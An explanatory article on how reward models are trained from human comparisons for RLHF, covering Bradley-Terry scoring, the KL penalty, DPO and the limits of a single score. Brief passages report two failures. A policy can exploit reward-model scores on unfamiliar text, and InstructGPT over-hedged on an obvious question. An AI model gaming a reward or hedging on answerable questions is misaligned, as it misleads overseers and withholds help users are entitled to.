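# Reward models trained on human preferences: why they are used and how well they capture what people want

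## How a reward model is trained from human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of an AI system a numerical score predicting how much people would prefer it to other outputs. Developers fit this network to a limited number of human judgements, then train a second network, the AI system itself, to produce outputs with higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it shapes much of the behaviour of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The reward model replaces a human judge because training uses far more outputs than people could read. At this stage, the system therefore learns about human preferences only through the score, which may capture them well or badly.

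The method began outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to written summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a general assistant and a predecessor of ChatGPT. The steps for language models have changed little since. Developers sample outputs, have people compare them, fit the reward model to the comparisons, and train the AI system on the reward model's score.

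### Collecting comparisons

Developers start with a language model that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They first fine-tune this model on examples of the task. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts and the summaries that the posters had written themselves. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the rule produces outputs from prompts.

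People called raters then judge the outputs. In one of the Reddit posts, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach the next day. In his own summary, he calls himself "terrified" and asks what to bring and what to do. The starting policy's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and ends with much the same questions. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. Both summaries have faults by that criterion, because the man wrote in the full post that he was only "a bit scared", and the policy's summary omits that this is his first date. The rater still has to pick one. That choice, stored with the post and the two summaries, is one comparison, and the team released a dataset of 64,832 of them.

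Other teams collect the judgements a little differently. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. For InstructGPT, forty contractors ranked several outputs at once, between four and nine per prompt according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Because these comparisons share a prompt, they are far from independent. The InstructGPT team averaged over the pairs from each prompt so that the reward model would not overfit to prompts with long rankings.

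### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each token in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that represents the text so far. The ordinary last layer turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size of the LLaMA models as 32,000 tokens, so their last layer produces 32,000 numbers.

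To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that produces a single score, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the last token of the output. Stiennon and colleagues started from their fine-tuned summariser and gave the new layer random weights, so the first scores were meaningless. But the rest of the network already held a lot of information about language, and training only had to connect that information to what raters like. The network processes the prompt with one output at a time, so it can later score an output without another to compare it with.

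(The name "reward model" also covers networks that predict whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Those learn from right and wrong answers, so the question of what people prefer hardly arises.)

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Raters supply choices and the network produces numbers, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

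P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. As r(A) increases relative to r(B), the probability approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The formula comes from food science. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to taste tests, which have no natural measuring scale and are easier to judge with few samples. In the original version, every item has a positive "worth" p, and the chance of choosing A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An item of worth 3 is therefore chosen over an item of worth 1 three times in four. Writing each worth as exp(r) and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the formula above. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed the same model for chess in 1929. Christiano and colleagues compare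 scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one of ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooling their choices gives eight of twenty, which doesn't reflect either judge's preference.

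Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that goes with his textbook, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

### One comparison, worked through

In the beach example, let A be the starting policy's summary and B the poster's own. Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5 (the summaries are real, but the scores are invented). The gap is 1.5, and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.22), a predicted chance of about 82% that a rater will choose A.

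Training then compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, which had a predicted chance of only 18%. The results for other gaps are as follows.

| r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance of A | Loss if the rater chooses A | Loss if the rater chooses B |
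| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

A training step shifts both scores in the direction that lowers the loss. Differentiating the loss shows that the chosen output's score rises, and the rejected output's score falls, by the step size times the probability the reward model had given to the rejected output. The scores therefore change more when the rater's choice is less expected. With a step size of 1 (much too big for real use, but easy to follow), a rater who chooses A moves A from 2.0 to 2.18 and B from 0.5 to 0.32, and the predicted chance of A rises from 82% to 87%. If the rater chooses B instead, A falls to 1.18, B rises to 1.32, and the predicted chance of A falls to 47%.

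Over many raters these pushes can cancel. If 82 out of 100 choose A, 82 pushes of size 0.18 widen the gap and 18 pushes of size 0.82 narrow it, so the gap stays at 1.5. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently raters pick one output over the other. It doesn't measure how much better that output is, so a trivial improvement that every rater notices would produce a very large gap.

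In a real network, training adjusts the weights, which changes the scores. The same weights produce every score, so a comparison about a beach date also shifts the scores of summaries about landlords and exams. This allows a reward model to score text that no rater has read, but it can also cause the model to learn a wrong pattern, for instance that longer is better. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because more passes tend to make the network fit the particular examples too closely.

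A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave each prediction unchanged, and the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. On that scale, a summary that scores 2.0 has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred to a reference summary of the same post that scores 0.

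Second, raters sometimes pick the wrong option by mistake, even when the other is obviously better. The plain formula treats such mistakes as very unlikely, so at a gap of 5, a single misplaced click produces a loss of 5.01. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 82% in the example to 79% and caps every prediction at 95%, which limits the loss from a single careless answer.

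### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model is trained, developers can use it to train the policy without new human judgements. The policy writes an output in response to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small adjustments. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts with human rankings and the policy on another 31,000 without human labels. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the cycle.

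The policy does not train on the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues used this reward for an output y to a prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the output, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting policy gave it. The developers choose β, which sets the strength of the second term. If the current policy is 20 times as likely to write a certain summary as the starting policy was, the logarithm is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the summary loses 0.3, and a score of 2.0 becomes a reward of 1.7. The average of the logarithm over everything the current policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, so the second term is known as the KL penalty.

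Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. One is variety. If only the score counted, the best possible policy would answer each prompt with its single highest-scoring output, every time. Under the penalty, the best policy instead takes the starting probability of each output, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting policy was equally likely to write summary A, with its score of 2.0, and summary B, with 0.5. At β = 1 the best policy writes A about 4.5 times as often as B. At β = 0.1 it writes A more than three million times as often, and B has in effect disappeared. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same relation to train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.)

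The other reason for the penalty is that raters compared only outputs from the starting policy and similar systems. For very different text, the reward model's score is a guess that no human judgement supports, and a policy trained to get a high score could end up producing exactly the text that the model scores too highly. The penalty discourages this but does not rule it out.

### Choice, score and utility

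The statement that a reward model learns "what people want" is loose because the phrase can mean three different things: the choice a rater clicks, the score that predicts such clicks, or utility, meaning how good an output really is for a given person.

In the beach date example, a person hired for the job chooses between summaries using a written criterion. The score is a neural network's prediction of choices like that one. The person with the most at stake is probably the poster, who wasn't asked which summary he preferred. The most useful summary for him might be whichever one gets him good advice from strangers by the next morning.

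A rater's choice is not quite the same as a preference. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, cites a 1973 argument by the economist Amartya Sen for this distinction, and he shows how much the form of the question matters. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle, so they had to favor one response, whereas the public comparison site LMArena lets people call a tie. Most developers then reduce whatever they collect to "chosen" and "rejected", so the training procedure treats strong and weak preferences the same.

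Turning clicks into a score also assumes that people have some underlying reward function that governs the feedback they give, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain. Researchers are often careful about how far they take this assumption. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, treat the reward model as a target for optimisation and decline to call it an accurate representation of human values. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

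Researchers can test how well a reward model predicts raters' choices by holding back some comparisons during training and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the output the rater picked. Judging whether the raters picked well requires different evidence. If they regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, perhaps because they don't have time to check, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give the wrong answer the higher score, and the policy will learn to write more answers like it.

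## Why a learned model stands in for the raters: cost and training experiments

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the policy produces in training. If a training run needs a million scores and a person takes one minute over each, the scoring would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. At the same pace, raters could make 50,000 comparisons in about 830 hours, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons could then score the million outputs without human raters.

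These proportions are realistic for the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, in which the policy wrote a million summaries during reinforcement learning and raters made about 65,000 comparisons. But one minute per comparison is too optimistic. The team reports that the comparisons took thousands of rater hours, partly because raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, and a million judgements at that pace would take about 31,000 hours.

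The case for using a reward model is weaker for InstructGPT, at least for a single training run. Raters ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, so they read between 132,000 and 297,000 outputs. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the policy then generated 256,000 outputs during reinforcement learning, about eight for each of its 31,000 prompts. Raters could have scored those outputs directly with about the same amount of reading. The reward model saved work because the team reused it to train policies of three sizes and used its scores to choose between versions of their other models.

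Using human raters would also slow training down. The InstructGPT policy changed after every batch of 512 outputs, and the next batch had to come from the changed policy. Forty raters working at a minute per output would need about 13 minutes for each of the run's 500 batches, and the computers would be idle for most of that time.

### Recognising good work without being able to produce it

Developers could also use the rater hours for demonstrations, where people produce good outputs and the policy learns to imitate them. This is impossible for some tasks, such as Christiano and colleagues' example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Anyone can see whether such a robot has done a backflip, though hardly any people could steer it through one.

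Imitation has a different weakness when people can demonstrate the task. A language model trained on demonstrations learns to make the demonstrated text more probable, word by word. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless ones, such as using a different synonym. It also teaches the model to imitate bad demonstrations along with good ones. A comparison adds the missing information by recording that one output is better than another.

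A reward model can stand in for raters only if it gives sensible scores to outputs that no rater has judged. Some evidence suggests it can. The larger reward model in the summarisation project was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts, but on summaries of news articles it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the raters agreed with one another (66.9%).

### Robots and Atari games

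Christiano and colleagues tested whether a few hours of human comparisons could replace a reward written by a programmer. They took tasks that already had such a reward, hid it from the policy and used it only to measure the results. The policy trained on the reward model's current scores while raters compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model trained on each new comparison.

The team ran every task with human comparisons and again with synthetic ones, for which a program looked up the hidden reward and always chose the clip that had earned more. Because the program never makes a mistake, its choices give a useful reference point. The team also trained policies directly on the hidden reward as a second reference.

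The contractors chose between clips by following instructions rather than their own tastes. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use height as the tiebreaker. For the Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes. The experiment therefore tests whether comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already written down. It provides little evidence about how well a reward model would capture what the contractors themselves wanted.

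On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the hidden reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, it worked slightly better. The authors suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human comparisons did clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

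The seven Atari games were harder, and raters made 5,500 comparisons per game. With synthetic comparisons, the method matched or nearly matched training on the hidden reward on BeamRider and Pong. It reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, although the policies still improved a lot. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. The paper lists rater error, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours as possible reasons.

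The Qbert policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of one or two seconds from that game is confusing to watch. In the driving game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the hidden reward with the same type of algorithm. The game gives points for overtaking, and a policy that acts at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the hidden reward gives it almost nothing to learn from, but the raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

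The team also trained behaviours for which no programmed reward existed. The Hopper robot learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat them, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the game Enduro, a policy learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this.

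These results are impressive for how little human time they took, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of tasks. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of three or five runs, so the finding that human comparisons beat synthetic ones on Ant could partly be luck. One of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks, and the researchers supplied all of them for the new behaviours. Those behaviours had no hidden reward to measure against, so they could be judged only from videos.

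### How much human time the reward model saved

In the Atari experiments, a policy trained for 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The raters saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips. These clips contained 275,000 steps in all, or about five hours of play, which is just over half a percent of the training total.

Christiano and colleagues describe the saving as roughly a thousandfold, though the Atari figures give a smaller factor, about 180, when counted in hours of play. Either saving made the human work affordable. The researchers estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing for the same run about $25. Since the computing already cost about as much as the labour, they concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring little benefit.

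That conclusion holds for short clips of simple games, which contractors judged in three to five seconds each, but not for long answers or work that only an expert can judge.

### Why raters compare and do not give scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores mainly because people found comparisons much easier to make consistently. Raters can compare two clips by looking at both, without having to remember what a score of seven out of ten meant an hour ago.

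They also tested whether comparisons are better for training when consistency is not a problem. Using the hidden reward, they fitted one reward model to synthetic comparisons and another to the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a lot, which made exact totals hard to predict. Neither version was consistently better on the Atari games, where the team had limited every reward to a range from −1 to 1. This limit removed the difficulty because it left, in effect, only the sign to predict.

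Clip length also affected how efficiently raters' time was used. Raters needed some time just to understand what was happening, so very short clips wasted effort. Beyond a certain length, the time per comparison grew in proportion to clip length, and the team used roughly the shortest clips for which this was true. They also tried to pick the most informative pairs by training three reward models and asking raters about clips on which the three disagreed. On some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

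The timing of the comparisons also mattered, because a reward model trained only on early behaviour could result in the policy learning seriously wrong behaviour later.

### From video clips to summaries

A summary has no hidden reward, so Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by how often raters preferred a policy's summary to the one the Reddit poster had written. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained against a reward model, was preferred 61% of the time. A model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters, also trained against a reward model, did better than both.

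Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, compared with 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size and 23% of those written by the posters themselves.

Part of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post, within a limit of 48 tokens. When the team controlled for length, the policies' advantage over the posters' summaries fell by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the difference between that policy and the imitation model of the same size.

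A bigger gap in the evidence is that the experiment doesn't show whether the same money spent on good demonstrations would have worked as well as comparisons. A fair test would have set thousands of hours of comparisons against thousands of hours of carefully written demonstrations, but the team could not afford to collect both. Its imitation models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had happened to write, and the experiment shows that comparisons and a reward model improved on those. The team expected comparisons to have the advantage on tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

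The policies also did well on news articles, which they had not been trained on. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. But the standard reference summaries for those articles are easy to beat, because raters preferred the article's first three sentences. Some references omitted a key point, and others contained information that wasn't in the article.

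### From summaries to a general assistant

InstructGPT offers a somewhat better comparison with demonstrations, because contractors wrote many of its demonstrations specifically for training. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, then trained the resulting model further against the reward model. At the largest size, raters preferred the final model to the version trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The final model used more human work in total, so this still isn't a comparison at equal cost, but it shows that training against the reward model brought improvements that training on those demonstrations had not.

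The difference from the original GPT-3 was much larger. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should only contain information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the policy had learned more than the particular preferences of its own raters.

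Training the largest policy took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" argues that, at least for OpenAI's customers, spending money on this kind of training brought more benefit than spending it on a larger model.

The training also made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team reduced most of these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text. The policy hedged too much as well. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there is no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball. The team suspects that this happened because its instructions asked raters to reward humility about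 what one knows. The reward model may have learned to score hedging highly even for questions with an obvious answer.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It starts from the relation between scores and the best policy under a KL penalty, written here as a formula:

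π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one, and the other symbols are the same as in the KL penalty. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible output. But it is the same for all outputs to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between two scores, so it cancels:

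r(A) − r(B) = β log( π(A)/π₀(A) ) − β log( π(B)/π₀(B) )

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so developers can put it into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly to predict the raters' choices.

The two summaries of the beach date can serve as an example again, assuming the starting policy was equally likely to write either. If the policy now writes A 4.5 times as often as B, and β is 1, the implied gap in scores is log 4.5, or 1.5. By the formula, that gap means an 82% chance that a rater prefers A. With β at 0.1, the same policy implies a gap of only 0.15 and a chance of 54%. If 82% of raters choose A, training will therefore keep making A more probable relative to B.

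DPO avoids training a separate reward model and generating new outputs during training. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and the raters' choices, so it inherits any flaws in either. A policy trained with DPO has an implied score for every output, although no separate network calculates it.

### Why a separate reward model can still help

In many studies, training with a separate reward model on fresh outputs gave better results than training directly on the fixed set of comparisons. In theory, the reward model should give no advantage, because it is trained only on those comparisons. It can't contain more information about people than they do, and it may lose some. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why it helps.

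They first proved that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences. The proof also assumes that training always finds the best solution.

They then compared the two routes in practice, using the Reddit summarisation task and Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In one version, a policy learned from the human comparisons by DPO. In the other, a reward model learned from the same comparisons, then ranked 25 summaries that the policy wrote for each post. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new comparison, and the policy learned from these comparisons, also by DPO. Both versions used the same starting model, training method and settings, so only the training data differed.

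The version with the reward model clearly did better. The difference in how often a judge preferred each version's summaries stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points when the team repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller portions of the human data. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO on the same comparisons, with no new human judgements.

The researchers considered several explanations for the difference. More training steps could not account for it, since they had kept the number equal. The larger supply of examples apparently could not either, because nearly tripling it with additional posts hardly changed the result. They also tried a narrower set of comparisons, in case reward models simply benefit more from varied data, and the reward model still improved results on top of DPO.

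The remaining explanation is that judging an output can be easier to learn than producing one. The paper's example is a maze. To judge a route, you only need to know that it must reach the goal without going through a wall, which a few examples can teach you. To find a route, you need to know which way to turn at every junction, which takes many more examples. With limited data, a network may learn the simple rule for judging quite well, and reinforcement learning can then find the complicated behaviour that satisfies it, whereas DPO has to learn that behaviour directly from the examples.

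A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not visibly better. Ouyang and colleagues similarly used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, even when the policy had 175 billion. In early tests, it produced policies as strong as those trained with larger reward models across a wide range of settings.

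Swamy and colleagues also tested cases where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. For two-word summaries, the reward model improved results by at most about one percentage point. When they replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary, the reward model brought no improvement. A network that can judge by ROUGE-L must know the reference summary, so it can just write that summary.

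I would not treat the matter as settled, and the researchers claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Almost all the experiments concern one task. The judge was usually GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, although the team got the same ranking from a calculation that didn't involve it. Two-word summaries also differ from longer ones in other ways, and there may just be less room to improve them. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with enough comparisons. It showed no sign of doing so in these experiments, but they used a single dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons.

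### Judgements from other AI systems and from software

Adding human comparisons improves a reward model only slowly. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If the trend continued, three more doublings, to 512,000 comparisons, would add a little over three points. At two minutes per comparison, that would take about 15,000 more rater hours. Developers therefore have a strong reason to look for judgements that don't need a rater.

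Another language model can supply the comparisons. In part of their work, Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better of two summaries in place of human raters. For the two-word summaries, which had no human data, GPT-4o wrote the candidates, ranked them, supplied the reference summaries and judged the final results. This is quick and cheap, and it suits an experiment about training methods, but the results only measure how well a policy matches GPT-4o's preferences. Learning whether people would agree still requires human ratings.

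Software can replace the rater when a program can check the result of a task. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. The synthetic comparisons in the Atari experiments also came from a program, which based them on the game's points. Reinforcement learning remains useful for such tasks. Swamy and colleagues mention OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two systems built for complex reasoning, as models that developers still train on their own newly generated outputs.

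A reward that can be checked automatically is useful only to the extent that it tracks what people want. ROUGE is easy to calculate and had long been used to evaluate summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from their imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. When they selected summaries for high ROUGE, quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected for a high reward model score. Only human comparisons could reveal this, because the problem didn't show up in the ROUGE values.

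For many requests, a program can't check whether the response is good. It can confirm that a story has the requested length, but whether the story is good depends on who reads it. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of the prompts customers had sent to OpenAI's models asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification or question answering, the kinds of task that automatic measures handle best. The team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections made up mostly of such easily measured tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

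## What one score can represent of one person's preferences: mathematical results

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but some errors would remain even with unlimited comparisons. To isolate those errors, suppose a single rater judges every pair of outputs so many times that developers know exactly how often she picks each one. This rules out errors from limited data or disagreement between raters. The remaining errors come from the model's form, which gives each output one number and assumes a fixed rule by which those numbers produce choices.

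### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero. A summary that scores 2.0 for one post may be worse than a summary that scores 1.0 for another. This does no harm when the policy only chooses between outputs for one prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) found no theoretical reason to compare only outputs for the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would give the prompts a common zero, but raters would have to decide, for example, whether a summary of the post about the beach date is better than a summary of a post about a landlord.

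The size of a score gap is also less certain than it looks. A rater who never makes mistakes always picks the better output, whether it is slightly or vastly better, so her choices reveal only the order. A rater who makes mistakes at the rates in the Bradley-Terry formula also reveals the size of the gap, because she makes more mistakes when the outputs are close. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this for sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Given unlimited data, Bradley-Terry choices between sequences of any length determine the reward for every step that can occur. Error-free choices can be consistent with every set of rewards that has the same order and the same zero point.

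Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if errors in judging the difference have a logistic distribution. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumes a normal distribution. Suppose the rater picks A over B 82% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The gap between C and D is then 3.0 times the gap between A and B under Bradley-Terry, but 2.5 times under Thurstone's model. These two choice rates aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

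### Strong preference or easy judgement

Even if we knew the right distribution, we still wouldn't know what a gap between two scores means. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts an obvious spelling error with dangerously wrong medical advice. In both cases, a rater almost always prefers the response without the error, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores the two corrections as equally large improvements.

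The reverse can happen too, when an important difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes a rater's choices with this formula (in slightly different notation):

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = d + a·Δ

P(A) and P(B) are the shares of comparisons in which she picks A and B, so the left-hand side is the score gap under the Bradley-Terry model. Δ is the difference she would find if she considered everything relevant. The multiplier a is how much of that difference she notices, and d is a default preference, such as a liking for a familiar format.

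Suppose two answers differ in utility by only 0.2, but anyone can see the difference, so a is 1. Another two differ by 4, but the problem is a subtle factual error, so a is only 0.05. With no default, the log odds are 0.2 in both cases, and the rater picks the better answer 55% of the time. Xing calls the pairs "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A reward model gives both the same small gap, and further comparisons only make the 55% estimate more precise. For any proposed utilities, some combination of a and d reproduces the rater's choices exactly. Low attention also increases the amount of data needed. If a falls by half, the minimum number of comparisons needed to tell which answer is better rises about fourfold.

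Experiments on human choice support the distinction. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports one in which the researchers set the value of every option, so the exact difference in value within each pair was known. People's errors still depended on how hard the options were to compare.

Some researchers hope to separate the two cases by measuring more than the choice itself. *Time will tell* (2018) assumes that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times on that basis to train reward models. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) instead compares choice rates before and after deliberation. Xing examined 31,854 choices by 25 people judging which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was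 largest. The response time for a single choice contained a little information about the size of the difference, and the choice itself contained almost none. But *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* found that difficulty of comparison also predicts response times, so a slow choice may still mean either that the options are close in utility or that they differ but are hard to compare.

### Cyclic preferences

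Some patterns of choice don't fit on a single scale. Suppose the rater picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. A rate of two in three corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so A should score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C. A would then score 1.39 more than C, which predicts that she picks A over C 80% of the time, but she does so only 33% of the time.

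The best-fitting scores are equal, and every prediction is 50%. Starting from equal scores, the training rule raises the chosen output's score by half a step and lowers the rejected output's score by the same amount. In three comparisons with B, A wins two and loses one, a net gain of half a step. In three comparisons with C, A wins one and loses two, a net drop of half a step. These changes cancel, as do those for B and C, so the scores stay equal. No other scores minimize the training loss, apart from those obtained by adding the same constant to all three. If the rater followed the cycle without exception, the fitted scores would still be equal, although her choices would be perfectly predictable.

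According to Xing, Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a person's choices only if the log odds of choosing each output over the next add up to zero around every loop of outputs. In the example, the total is three times 0.69, or 2.08. Replacing Bradley-Terry with another formula would not help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a score of any kind can represent preferences only if they are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

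Choices can violate Xing's condition without forming a cycle, and the fitted scores may then rank the outputs wrongly. The table gives one instance of an example by Xing in which A is best, B is second and C is worst.

| Pair | How often the rater picks the better output | What the best-fitting scores predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

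The rater favours the better output in every pair, yet the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B gets the top score because it beats C so reliably. This could happen if B and C are so alike that C's fault stands out, while A takes a different approach and is harder to compare with either. For a single scale to represent these preferences, the rater would have to pick A over C at least 88% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines this requirement as strong stochastic transitivity.

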